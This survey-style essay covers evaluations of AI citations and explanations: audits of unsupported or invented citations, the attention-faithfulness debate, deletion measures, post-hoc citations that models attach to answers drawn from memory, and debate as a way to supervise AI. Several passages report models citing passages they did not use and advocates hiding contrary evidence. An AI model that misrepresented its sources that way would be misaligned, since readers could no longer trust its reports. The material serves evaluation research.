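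Citation recall should count an invented source as a failure, since a page that doesn't exist supports nothing. But some audits exclude pages that cannot be opened, so an invented page might not lower a system's score. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) excluded about 15% of addresses for this reason.

### Real sources that do not support the statement

A working link is now weak evidence that the source supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited research agents that answer biomedical questions and found invented identifiers in only about 35 of 4,863 citations (0.7%). But according to an LLM judge, 15.9% of the citations to real records did not support the claims beside them.

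In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people judge four search engines that write answers. The share of sentences fully supported by their citations (citation recall) ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity. The share of citations that supported their sentences (citation precision) ranged from 63.6% for YouChat to 89.5% for Bing Chat. Bing Chat's recall was only 58.7%, so many of its sentences lacked full support even though most of its citations were good. In the 2024 medical audit, about 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

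Onweller and colleagues tested 14 more recent models on 130 research questions, using an LLM judge that they had calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported the facts they were cited for only 39% to 77% of the time, with GPT-5 Mini lowest and Claude Opus 4.5 highest. These figures may understate how often a source supports the sentence next to the link, because a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it, and a fact counted as unsupported if the judge was uncertain.

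Citations became less accurate when the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's facts that the cited sources supported fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. Nearly all links still worked and were on topic. They suspect that the models lose track of which information came from which source as the material accumulates.

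Hirsch and colleagues traced such mistakes step by step through the research agents on 20 tasks. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose at the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims its material did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source or relying on a note that had no citation. A low score can mean that a claim has no basis, or that it has one the reader cannot find. The LLM judge agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited material and giving it raw snippets instead of another model's notes raised citation recall by about 5 points.

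Correct answers often have poor support too. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit of the AI-written summaries that appear above Google's search results. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building judge models, checked 1,609 summaries produced for questions with known answers. About 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were correct and had support for every claim. On the 158 questions Oumi could compare across two versions of Google's model, correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some reference answers were wrong. Oumi compared claims only with the pieces of text that Google's links point to, so support elsewhere on the page would not have counted.

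Many of these cases involve partial support. Across all the summaries, Oumi found support for 67% of claims, so failed summaries often contained some supported claims. Partial support can mislead a reader who finds the first half of a sentence in the source and assumes the rest is there too. Recall and precision count partial support and an unrelated page alike as failures, so passage E in the bridge example would score 0 in either case. Gao and colleagues' human judges could mark a citation as partial support, but their automatic judge could not.

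### What the two scores miss

An unreliable source can receive full marks. If passage A in the bridge example were an anonymous forum post with the wrong year, the statement would still follow from it, and both scores would stay the same. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common sources among the 5,380 that Oumi collected. Facebook appeared in 5% of correct summaries and 7% of incorrect ones, so its presence barely helps a reader judge whether a summary is correct.

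*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) rated 1,517 references that nine chatbots gave when answering 30 questions in July 2025. Each reference was scored from 1 to 4 on five qualities, including authority, accuracy and relevance. Qwen's references had the second-highest average for authority (3.22) but the lowest for accuracy (2.27) and relevance (2.03). Invented references may explain part of this, because they automatically received the lowest marks for accuracy and relevance but could still earn points for authority from the supposed publisher's name.

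Even a respected source may be unsuitable for a user's purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates whether a source exists and supports a claim from whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. A study's adequacy depends on things like its design, its age and the people it covered. For example, a trial in adults could fully support a sentence about a drug's safety but still be a poor guide to treating a child.

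Omitted contrary sources are harder to detect, because both scores depend only on the answer and the sources it cites. If another page dated the bridge to 1933 and the chatbot left it out, recall and precision would not change. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues studied answers to questions on which people disagree, and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against the position in the question. By this measure, 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's research agent and 94.8% from Copilot's were one-sided. The measure is indirect, because it does not establish that a good contrary source existed, and on some questions nearly all the evidence may point one way.

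*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should connect each important claim to specific evidence and show where sources contradict each other. In *PaperTrail* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues built an interface that does part of this for scientific papers. A language model extracts the claims from each paper in advance. When a user asks a question, the system breaks the answer into claims and matches them with those in the papers. It then marks claims in the answer that have no match and shows claims from the papers that the answer left out. A reader can thus notice an omitted finding, but only if it appears in a paper already in the collection.

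## Must evidence show the model's real reasons?

A model can reach an answer by a shortcut and then show a passage that happens to support it. Suppose a classifier has learned that patients on one ward usually have pneumonia. It predicts pneumonia for a new patient because the ward's name appears in the note, and an extractor then finds the radiologist's sentence about the chest X-ray. The doctor can confirm the diagnosis from that sentence, even though the classifier didn't use it. Pruthi and colleagues' system could behave this way, since it picks the label first.

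### The dispute over attention

Researchers once hoped that attention weights would show a model's reasons directly. In the classifiers of the late 2010s, an encoder turned each word into a vector hₜ, and an attention layer gave each word a weight αₜ, with the weights adding up to 1. The model made its prediction from the weighted sum Σₜ αₜhₜ. A heavily weighted word contributed more to this sum, so highlighting it as a reason seemed natural.

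Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights reveal a model's reasons, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's weight and the effect of leaving the word out was only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then kept the rest of the trained model fixed and searched for very different weights that left the prediction unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", from "what a waste of time", and the new ones emphasised "was", but the model's output stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Jain and Wallace concluded that highlighting "waste" would mislead a reader, since "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible.

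*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for systems that extract evidence, suggests that the encoder is the likely cause. The encoder mixes words together, so the vector for "was" also carries information from its neighbours. Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed much better with the other measures in a simpler model that encoded each word separately.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention can provide an explanation even if it is not the only one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had adjusted the weights for one review at a time, separately from the part of the model that computes them, and so had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. The average review in the collection has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one output to hold steady, and it is not surprising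 that alternatives exist.

Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the attention weights differed less dramatically. They then gave each set of weights to a simple classifier that read every word in isolation. On film reviews, it reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the original weights contained information about which words matter. On a task about types of anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked just as well. For sorting news articles, attention barely mattered, because making all the model's attention weights equal lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960.

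Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions about when two decisions use the same reasoning. Jain and Wallace assumed that similar decisions on similar inputs should have similar explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared whole models that make the same decisions. Either approach can produce a counterexample to the claim that a method is faithful, but a counterexample doesn't show how faithful the method usually is.

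Researchers still use attention to pick out supporting text, but they may now test whether that text affected the prediction. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case. The researchers remove the sentences with the most attention and check whether the predictions change.

### Measuring faithfulness by deletion

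DeYoung and colleagues define two measures of this kind. Let m(x) be the probability the model assigns to its predicted label given the document x, and let r be the evidence.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the model based its prediction on the evidence, removing the evidence should lower the prediction's probability a lot, and keeping only the evidence should lower it very little. The first drop is called comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency, so faithful evidence has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

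An imaginary classifier relies heavily on genre. Given the full review "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", it assigns the label "negative" a probability of 0.90.

| Evidence | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "horror" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "lacks cohesion" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Both measures rate "horror" higher, which is correct for this classifier. But a developer who used them to choose what readers see would replace the useful phrase with "horror", which is useless to readers.

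Some methods score every word instead of choosing a passage. For these, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. On film reviews, attention matched human annotations better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where 1 is best), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). On a reading-comprehension task, attention again matched human annotations better, but its comprehensiveness was 0.036, barely above the 0.029 for words ranked at random and well below LIME's 0.213. LIME matched human annotations better than attention on two of the seven datasets and had higher comprehensiveness on all seven.

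Deletion has a weakness, because it produces text unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Without "lacks cohesion", the review above becomes "A horror movie that". If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the broken sentence may have caused some of the fall, rather than the missing criticism. A classifier can also give a confident answer to a meaningless fragment, which makes the fragment look sufficient. In the *ERASER* task based on clinical trial reports, words chosen at random had a sufficiency of −0.026, so on average the model was slightly more confident with random words than with the full report. That model was weak, with an F1 of 0.43, and may have made little use of the text.

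One remedy, called ROAR, retrains the model on the shortened texts so that they are no longer unfamiliar. DeYoung and colleagues reuse the existing model, which takes less computation and tests the model that made the prediction, whereas a retrained model might rely on different words. Neither approach deals with repetition, which can distort these measures as it can distort ContextCite's results.

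Researchers can avoid broken sentences by replacing text with something equally natural, as Kaushik and colleagues did when they had workers rewrite film reviews. Recent tests of citations use the same idea.

### Citations written after the fact

A chatbot can name the capital of Germany without reading anything. If it also has a document stating that the capital is Berlin, it will probably cite that document, and the reader can't tell whether the answer came from the document or from the model's training. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call finding a source to fit an answer the model already had post-rationalisation. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching before writing.) By their definition, a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it.

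Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer with citations, by having it answer questions using five Wikipedia passages. They then took a few cited words from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. When the model repeated those words, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

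These figures show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. They don't establish Wallat and colleagues' assumption that the model had answered from memory, because it could have taken the answer from a good passage and then cited a bad one.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and controlled for how often the model would have cited each passage anyway. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited that summary instead. This happened for about 14% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9% on another and 3% on a set that used web pages. Other groups had trained three search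 agents from the same model, with rewards that depended on correct answers but not on citations, and these agents did no better.

Raw rates can mislead without the control. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model already cited elsewhere in its answer, the new answers cited those passages 79% to 90% of the time. The rate was even higher, 100%, without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage really does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it may only be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

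A more direct test is to change the fact itself. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) took a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the model again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and its memory if it repeated the original. Qwen2.5-7B gave the false date of 1967 for the first iPhone, but it still dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1037, citing passages in which the date was now 1866.

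Abbas and colleagues found that, across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. In the four models that cited regularly, at least 89% of the claims from memory had a citation. The share of claims from memory depends on how false the new value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the new date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. It is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date, and Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to contradictory evidence.

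Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the edited passage even when it had the original value in memory. It did so in 191 of the 220 cases where it could produce that value without any passages. When the passage and the model's memory agree, as they usually do, the test cannot show which one the model used. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite, a deletion method, on the same model, and it separated claims based on memory from claims based on the passages no better than chance.

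Automatic checks of whether a passage supports a claim also did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues say this is unavoidable because a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That is plausible in ordinary use, but in their experiment the edits had removed the original value, and none of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing that value. The checker missed contradictions that a person could have seen by opening the source.

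van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model for the cause. They gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, from one run to the other, and measured whether the model became more likely to add a citation. When the question and the document both mentioned Uganda, changing the activations at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or prevent the citation. The activations at the answer itself were not among the most decisive. This suggests that the model decides whether to cite partly by matching names, in parallel with working out the answer, though the evidence comes from one model and short factual questions.

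Similar doubts apply to the reasoning that models write out. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), which concerns legal questions, summarises earlier findings that models can settle on an answer before they write the reasoning, or leave out the part of the prompt that actually swayed them. A model can also name a real and relevant statute on which its verdict doesn't depend. *LIFT* (2025) measures such dependence by replacing one step of the reasoning with a false statement:

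faithfulness of step i = log p(answer | original reasoning) − log p(answer | reasoning with step i changed)

If the change lowers the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.40, the step scores 0.69. If the probability falls only to 0.78, the step scores about 0.03. A low score can mean that the model did not use the step to reach its answer, but it can also mean that the model detected the false statement and disregarded it, as some models did with the absurd dates. Sun proposes a framework for testing whether such measures are reliable.

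### Checking a single answer

Fok and Weld argue that for an isolated decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the user can verify the answer. They draw on Daniel Kahneman's account of how people often solve a problem by quick intuition and then justify the answer with slower reasoning. The justification can help someone check the answer even though it doesn't describe how the person found it. For example, a person might guess that 91 is not a prime number and only later notice that 7 × 13 = 91, which proves the answer correct wherever the guess came from. The thousands of weights in a large linear model describe exactly how it reached its answer, but nobody could use them to check whether the answer is right.

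Showing the real reason can even make a user's decision worse. Suppose the classifier correctly labels the horror film's review negative, but because of the film's genre. Fok and Weld note that a user who sees a bad reason may reject a correct answer. Even a user who avoids that mistake still has to work out the answer alone, whereas seeing "lacks cohesion" would have been enough to confirm the label.

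Abbas and colleagues take the opposite view of citations. They argue that a passage does not confirm a claim that it agrees with but did not produce. This seems too strong. A reliable document that gives Berlin as Germany's capital confirms the answer whether the model read it there or remembered it. If the model copied the answer from the document, the agreement between them adds no evidence beyond the document itself.

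Wallat and colleagues have a better argument for faithfulness, which is that legal and medical documents can be too complex for simple checking. A reader who can't judge whether a source supports an answer might at least want to know whether the model used it. But a model can use a source and still draw a wrong answer from it, so knowing that the source was used is a poor substitute for checking the answer against it.

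### Where verification is not enough

Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and exclude audits and debugging, where the question is about the model itself. For example, a regulator might want to know whether a lender's model penalises applicants from certain neighbourhoods. Every refusal might come with a true and relevant sentence about missed payments, and the regulator could read thousands of them without learning the answer. Changing the neighbourhood in each application and seeing whether the decision changes would be a better test. Faithfulness also matters to the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, because a defendant may have a legal interest in how the model reached its prediction.

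The answer is less clear when people use a model repeatedly. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn what a system can do over time. A doctor who checks every prediction doesn't need to know the model's reasons. If she checks a random sample of 200 and finds 190 correct, she can expect about 95% accuracy on similar patients, still without knowing the reasons. But she can't tell from the sample which kinds of patient the model will get wrong, or whether its accuracy will last when the patients change.

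The pneumonia classifier would become much less accurate if the hospital began sending different patients to the ward. Doctors could not have predicted this by reading the sentences from past X-ray reports, because the classifier's predictions never depended on them. A doctor who still read the sentence for each new patient could catch the mistakes, but one who had stopped checking after a long run of good evidence would not.

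Good results can hide the fact that evidence doesn't show the model's real reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They would be responding to a signal that happens to go with correct answers, not verifying anything, and on new texts the signal could disappear without their noticing.

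Passages chosen for their persuasiveness are a problem even for a single decision. DeYoung and colleagues cite work by Pruthi and others showing that attention weights can easily be made deceptive. But an extractor can also find support for a wrong label without anyone intending to deceive, as with the favourable review that disputes the critics.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and the extractor finds a convincing passage for 95% of the correct labels and 60% of the wrong ones. Readers will see 855 convincing passages for correct labels and 60 for wrong ones, so a convincing passage raises the chance that the label is right only from 90% to about 93%. If the extractor found convincing passages for just 5% of the wrong labels, the chance would rise to over 99%.

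Faithfulness would not solve this problem. If a classifier treated the critics' opinion as the reviewer's own, a faithful system would display that opinion, and the reader might make the same mistake. Seeing the surrounding sentences, or the strongest passage for the opposite label, would help the reader more.

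## When does evidence make a prediction checkable?

Whether a passage is good evidence depends on what the system has predicted and on how much else the reader needs to know. For example, the phrase "lacks cohesion" is enough to show that a six-word film review is negative, but the writer of a 600-word review containing that phrase might still have liked the film.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves the decisions a person makes with a system's help only to the extent that it lets the person verify the system's answer. A person who can't verify any answers can either accept them all and be as accurate as the system, or ignore them and be as accurate as they would be alone. To do better than both, the person has to accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

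### Finding an answer and checking it

Some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to the certificates of NP-complete problems. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving these problems, but anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. One example is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. The number of possible colourings grows exponentially with the number of points, but a finished colouring serves as a certificate that can be checked by looking at each link once.

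A maze is similar for a person. If a system says only that a maze has a way out, the person has to solve the maze to check this. If the system also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The comparison is loose, since a computer can solve a maze quickly, but a person needs less effort to check a path than to find one.

The drawn path can prove that the maze has a way out, but not that it has none. If the path crosses a wall, another might still work. Likewise, a bad colouring doesn't prove that no valid colouring exists.

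Whether evidence makes a prediction checkable also depends on the question. Fok and Weld imagine a person trying to find the nearest of three exits from a maze. A path to the exit that the system recommends doesn't help much, because the person still has to look for shorter paths to the other two. They predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. The person could then compare the three lengths, but would still have to trust that each path was the shortest to its exit.

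Their two examples of highlighted text differ in whether the highlighted text is enough to check the prediction. In the first, a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence that says so in a trusted source. The reader needs only that sentence to check the answer. In the second, a system wrongly labels a film review positive and highlights passages of praise. The reader would have to see the rest of the review to learn that the reviewer goes on to criticise the characters and ends by calling the film terrible.

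Pruthi and colleagues tested their system on long film reviews, which present the same problem. A highlighted phrase can make a verdict on a film more likely, but it seldom settles the verdict. A radiologist's sentence about pneumonia is closer to the Einstein example, if the doctor trusts the report and no later note corrects it.

The reader also needs some knowledge. Fok and Weld draw on psychological studies in which a group could solve a puzzle if one member had the right answer and could demonstrate it to the others. The others had to know enough to recognise a correct solution. The X-ray sentence might therefore let a doctor, but not the patient, verify the diagnosis.

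### What checking can add

Fok and Weld give an extreme example, in which a system sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let people tell perfectly whether each answer is right, so they accept the right answers and work out the rest themselves. A person who is 80% accurate alone would then reach

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

and a person who is 50% accurate alone would reach 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55. Even a very bad system helps a little. The calculation assumes that people do as well on the images the system gets wrong as on the others.

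It also depends heavily on perfect checking. If the first person accepted one in ten of the system's wrong answers, joint accuracy would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.748, which is worse than working alone. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the same lapse would only lower joint accuracy from 98% to about 97%.

People using a model can sometimes do better than either the person or the model alone, without verifying individual answers. Fok and Weld mention photographers who let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to be wrong.

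### The evidence for the theory

Fok and Weld compared their theory with published experiments. Their table has 29 entries, each pairing a task with a type of explanation. In 5 entries, the explanation let people verify the system's answer, and people working with the system did better than either alone. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification, and there was no such improvement. The other 3 are ambiguous. In these, people and the system did better together even though the explanation did not allow verification. But they also did better together when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

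This fits the theory very well, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results. Two of the entries show how much judgement this involved. Both concern multiple-choice questions about long texts, with written reasons for the answers. Fok and Weld classified one, which had shown no improvement, as not allowing verification. They classified the other, which had shown an improvement and in which people could converse with the model, as allowing it. The conversation may justify the difference, but someone who hadn't seen the results might have classified the two alike.

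The type of explanation varied too. Of the 21 unsuccessful entries, 19 used scores, highlights or image maps to show which parts of the input influenced the model, while the table lists no such explanation among the 5 successful entries. The table therefore can't show whether verification or something else about these explanations made the difference. A better test would have people classify the tasks without knowing the results, or vary how easy an explanation is to check while keeping the task the same.

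### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report experiments on overreliance and argue that it is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a correct answer. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check. For example, reading a written argument about a passage can take as long as reading the passage.

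Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its path to the exit went through a wall. In the experiment on difficulty, which had 340 participants, drawing this path reduced overreliance on the AI in mazes of 50 by 50 squares. It made no clear difference in 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 mazes, which people could solve more easily themselves.

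The format of the explanation also mattered. When Vasconcelos and colleagues wrote the path beside the maze as a list of directions ("left, up, right") instead of drawing it, people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation. The list contained the same information as the drawing, but people had to trace the path through the maze themselves. In another experiment, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

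One version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and its 15 participants accepted none of the wrong answers. Few real systems could do this, because a system that makes a mistake usually cannot mark where the mistake is. A program that can detect the crossed wall could reject the answer without asking a person.

The trade-off can be put as a simple rule, which is an illustration and not a finding from these experiments. A person should check an answer when

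p × L × c > k

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss if nobody notices, c is the chance that checking would catch the error, and k is the cost of checking. Suppose a system that processes insurance claims is wrong 4% of the time, a mistake costs $500, and checking catches three mistakes in four. Checking is then worth 0.04 × $500 × 0.75 = $15 per claim. If a clerk can read a highlighted sentence for 50 cents' worth of time but would need $40 worth to read the whole file, the clerk should read the sentence and not the file.

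If the system were wrong only once in 1,000 claims, checking would be worth about 38 cents, and even reading the sentence would not be worthwhile. So people may have good reason to stop checking as systems improve, although a few expensive mistakes will then get through. The person checking also often doesn't bear the loss, and may check less than they should under the rule.

Evidence can affect c as well as k. A misleading passage is quick to read but makes the error harder to catch. Even people who open the evidence miss errors. In a fact-checking experiment that Sun reports, 205 of 208 participants opened at least one of the two evidence documents, yet participants followed the AI's wrong predictions about 36% of the time.

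### Predictions that no single passage can settle

Suppose a system reads a patient's record and predicts that the patient has no allergy to penicillin. One note about an allergic reaction to the drug would refute this, but no single note can confirm it as firmly, because another part of the record may mention an allergy. A line that reads "no known allergies" supports the prediction, but someone may have written it before a reaction occurred. To confirm the prediction, the doctor would need to know that the search covered the whole record and would have found any mention of the allergy, however it was worded.

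A summary of many passages is harder to check with quotations. If a system reports that 70% of 400 customer reviews are negative, five angry quotations show only that at least five customers were angry. The system could find five such quotations even if only 10% of the reviews were negative. The reader would learn more from reviews picked at random. If 35 out of 50 were negative, the true share would probably be within about 13 points of 70%. But reading 50 reviews takes much longer than reading five quotations.

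No evidence can settle a forecast when it is made, because the outcome has not occurred yet. A document can confirm that a borrower missed three payments but not that the borrower will miss the next one. Several of the 21 unsuccessful entries in Fok and Weld's table are forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or how a share price will move.

The usual definition of appropriate reliance, that people should accept a system's correct answers and reject its wrong ones, also works poorly for forecasts. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which a system makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the lender should have accepted one prediction and rejected the other, though nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the lender followed whichever could be expected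 to do better, the lender's own judgment or the system's. For forecasts, the best guide to which will do better is usually a record of how past predictions turned out.

### Evidence for and against each answer

A genuine, relevant passage can still mislead if the system has left out passages that point the other way. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that systems stop recommending one answer and defending it. Miller compares a friend called Bluster, who always states an opinion and argues for it, with one called Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

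Miller calls the Prudence approach evaluative AI, and illustrates it with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the trainees who made the best decisions settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it.

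Miller accepts that this takes more effort than reading a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-term clinical case study, likewise describes the approach as better suited to fields such as medicine and law, where mistakes are serious and experts have time to weigh the options.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. For each feature x of a house and each price range h, the participants could see the weight of evidence:

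log( P(x | h) / P(x | not h) )

If a feature is three times as common among low-priced houses as among the others, the ratio is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so the feature supports "low". A negative logarithm means the feature counts against "low". The table gives the rates at which participants agreed with a wrong prediction and disagreed with a right one, whether or not they could see the prediction.

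| What participants saw | Agreed when the model was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence on it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three price ranges, with no prediction | 53% | 24% |

Agreement with wrong predictions fell by about 20 points when the prediction was hidden. Adding evidence on the other price ranges had almost no further effect on that agreement, but it greatly reduced disagreement with right predictions. People who saw evidence on all three ranges also gave somewhat better probability estimates than the others and took no longer.

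The model was wrong on half the houses, which favours any display that makes people more sceptical. If the same rates held for a model that was wrong 10% of the time, people would mishandle about 27% of its predictions with evidence on all three ranges, compared with 23% when they saw the prediction. People might behave differently with a better model, but the advantage of withholding the prediction depends on how often the model is wrong.

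Seeing all the options also didn't protect people when the evidence was wrong. For one house, the evidence strongly favoured "medium" and counted against "high", which was the right answer. All the participants chose "medium". The evidence for every option came from the same model, so one mistake affected all of it.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) extended the comparison to text. Its 290 participants decided whether a theme was present in a text and marked the words that supported their decision. Some saw a recommendation, some explored the evidence without one, and others got a mixture of the two or no help. The groups differed mainly in bias, meaning how ready people were to say that the theme was present, and not in how well they performed.

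### Debates with quotations

In a debate, two people or models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Researchers have mainly studied debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that people can't easily answer alone. When the debaters quote from a document, the experiments also test whether readers benefit from seeing evidence for both sides.

The early results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people 90 seconds to answer a question about a story that was typically about 5,000 words long. Everyone could open the story. Some also saw quotations that writers had chosen to support the right answer and a wrong one, and others saw those quotations with written arguments. People did best with the quotations but no arguments, and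 worst with only the story.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added replies to the opposing argument and allowed judges up to five minutes. When the payment scheme gave judges little reason to abstain, they answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and replies. The difference was not statistically significant.

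In later experiments, the judges could not read the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, many of them from a university debating team, who could reveal short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates. When they heard from only one advocate, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over a single advocate.

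In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate between language models, 78% after hearing only one advocate, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers.

These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Parrish et al. tested whether arguments add anything to quotations from both sides, while Michael et al. and Khan et al. tested whether two sides are better than one. In all of this work, the quotations seem to matter more than the arguments. When Khan et al. used a language model as the judge, it was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, because the arguments made the wrong answer more persuasive. Of the human judges they surveyed, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

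Khan and colleagues also analyzed the human judges' mistakes. When judges heard from a single advocate, 74% of their mistakes happened partly because they failed to get the key passage from an advocate arguing for the wrong answer. The advocate quoted real sentences that seemed to support that answer and avoided the rest. Judges could ask questions, but when no contrary passage appeared, they couldn't tell whether none existed or the advocate was hiding one. Someone who reads only a highlighted span or a cited sentence has the same problem.

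In a debate, each side has a reason to quote passages its opponent left out, which seems to change the effect of persuasiveness. When Khan and colleagues had their models write several arguments and kept the most persuasive, language-model judges became more accurate after debates but less accurate after hearing a single advocate. Debate still fails if the debater with the right answer searches badly for evidence. Poor quotations from that debater contributed to 67% of the human judges' mistakes in debates.

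The setting was also favourable. Each question had two possible answers, one of them right, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Khan and colleagues point out that without this confirmation, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was true.

More recent experiments have used material other than fiction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates about disputed factual claims. Language models assigned human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time.

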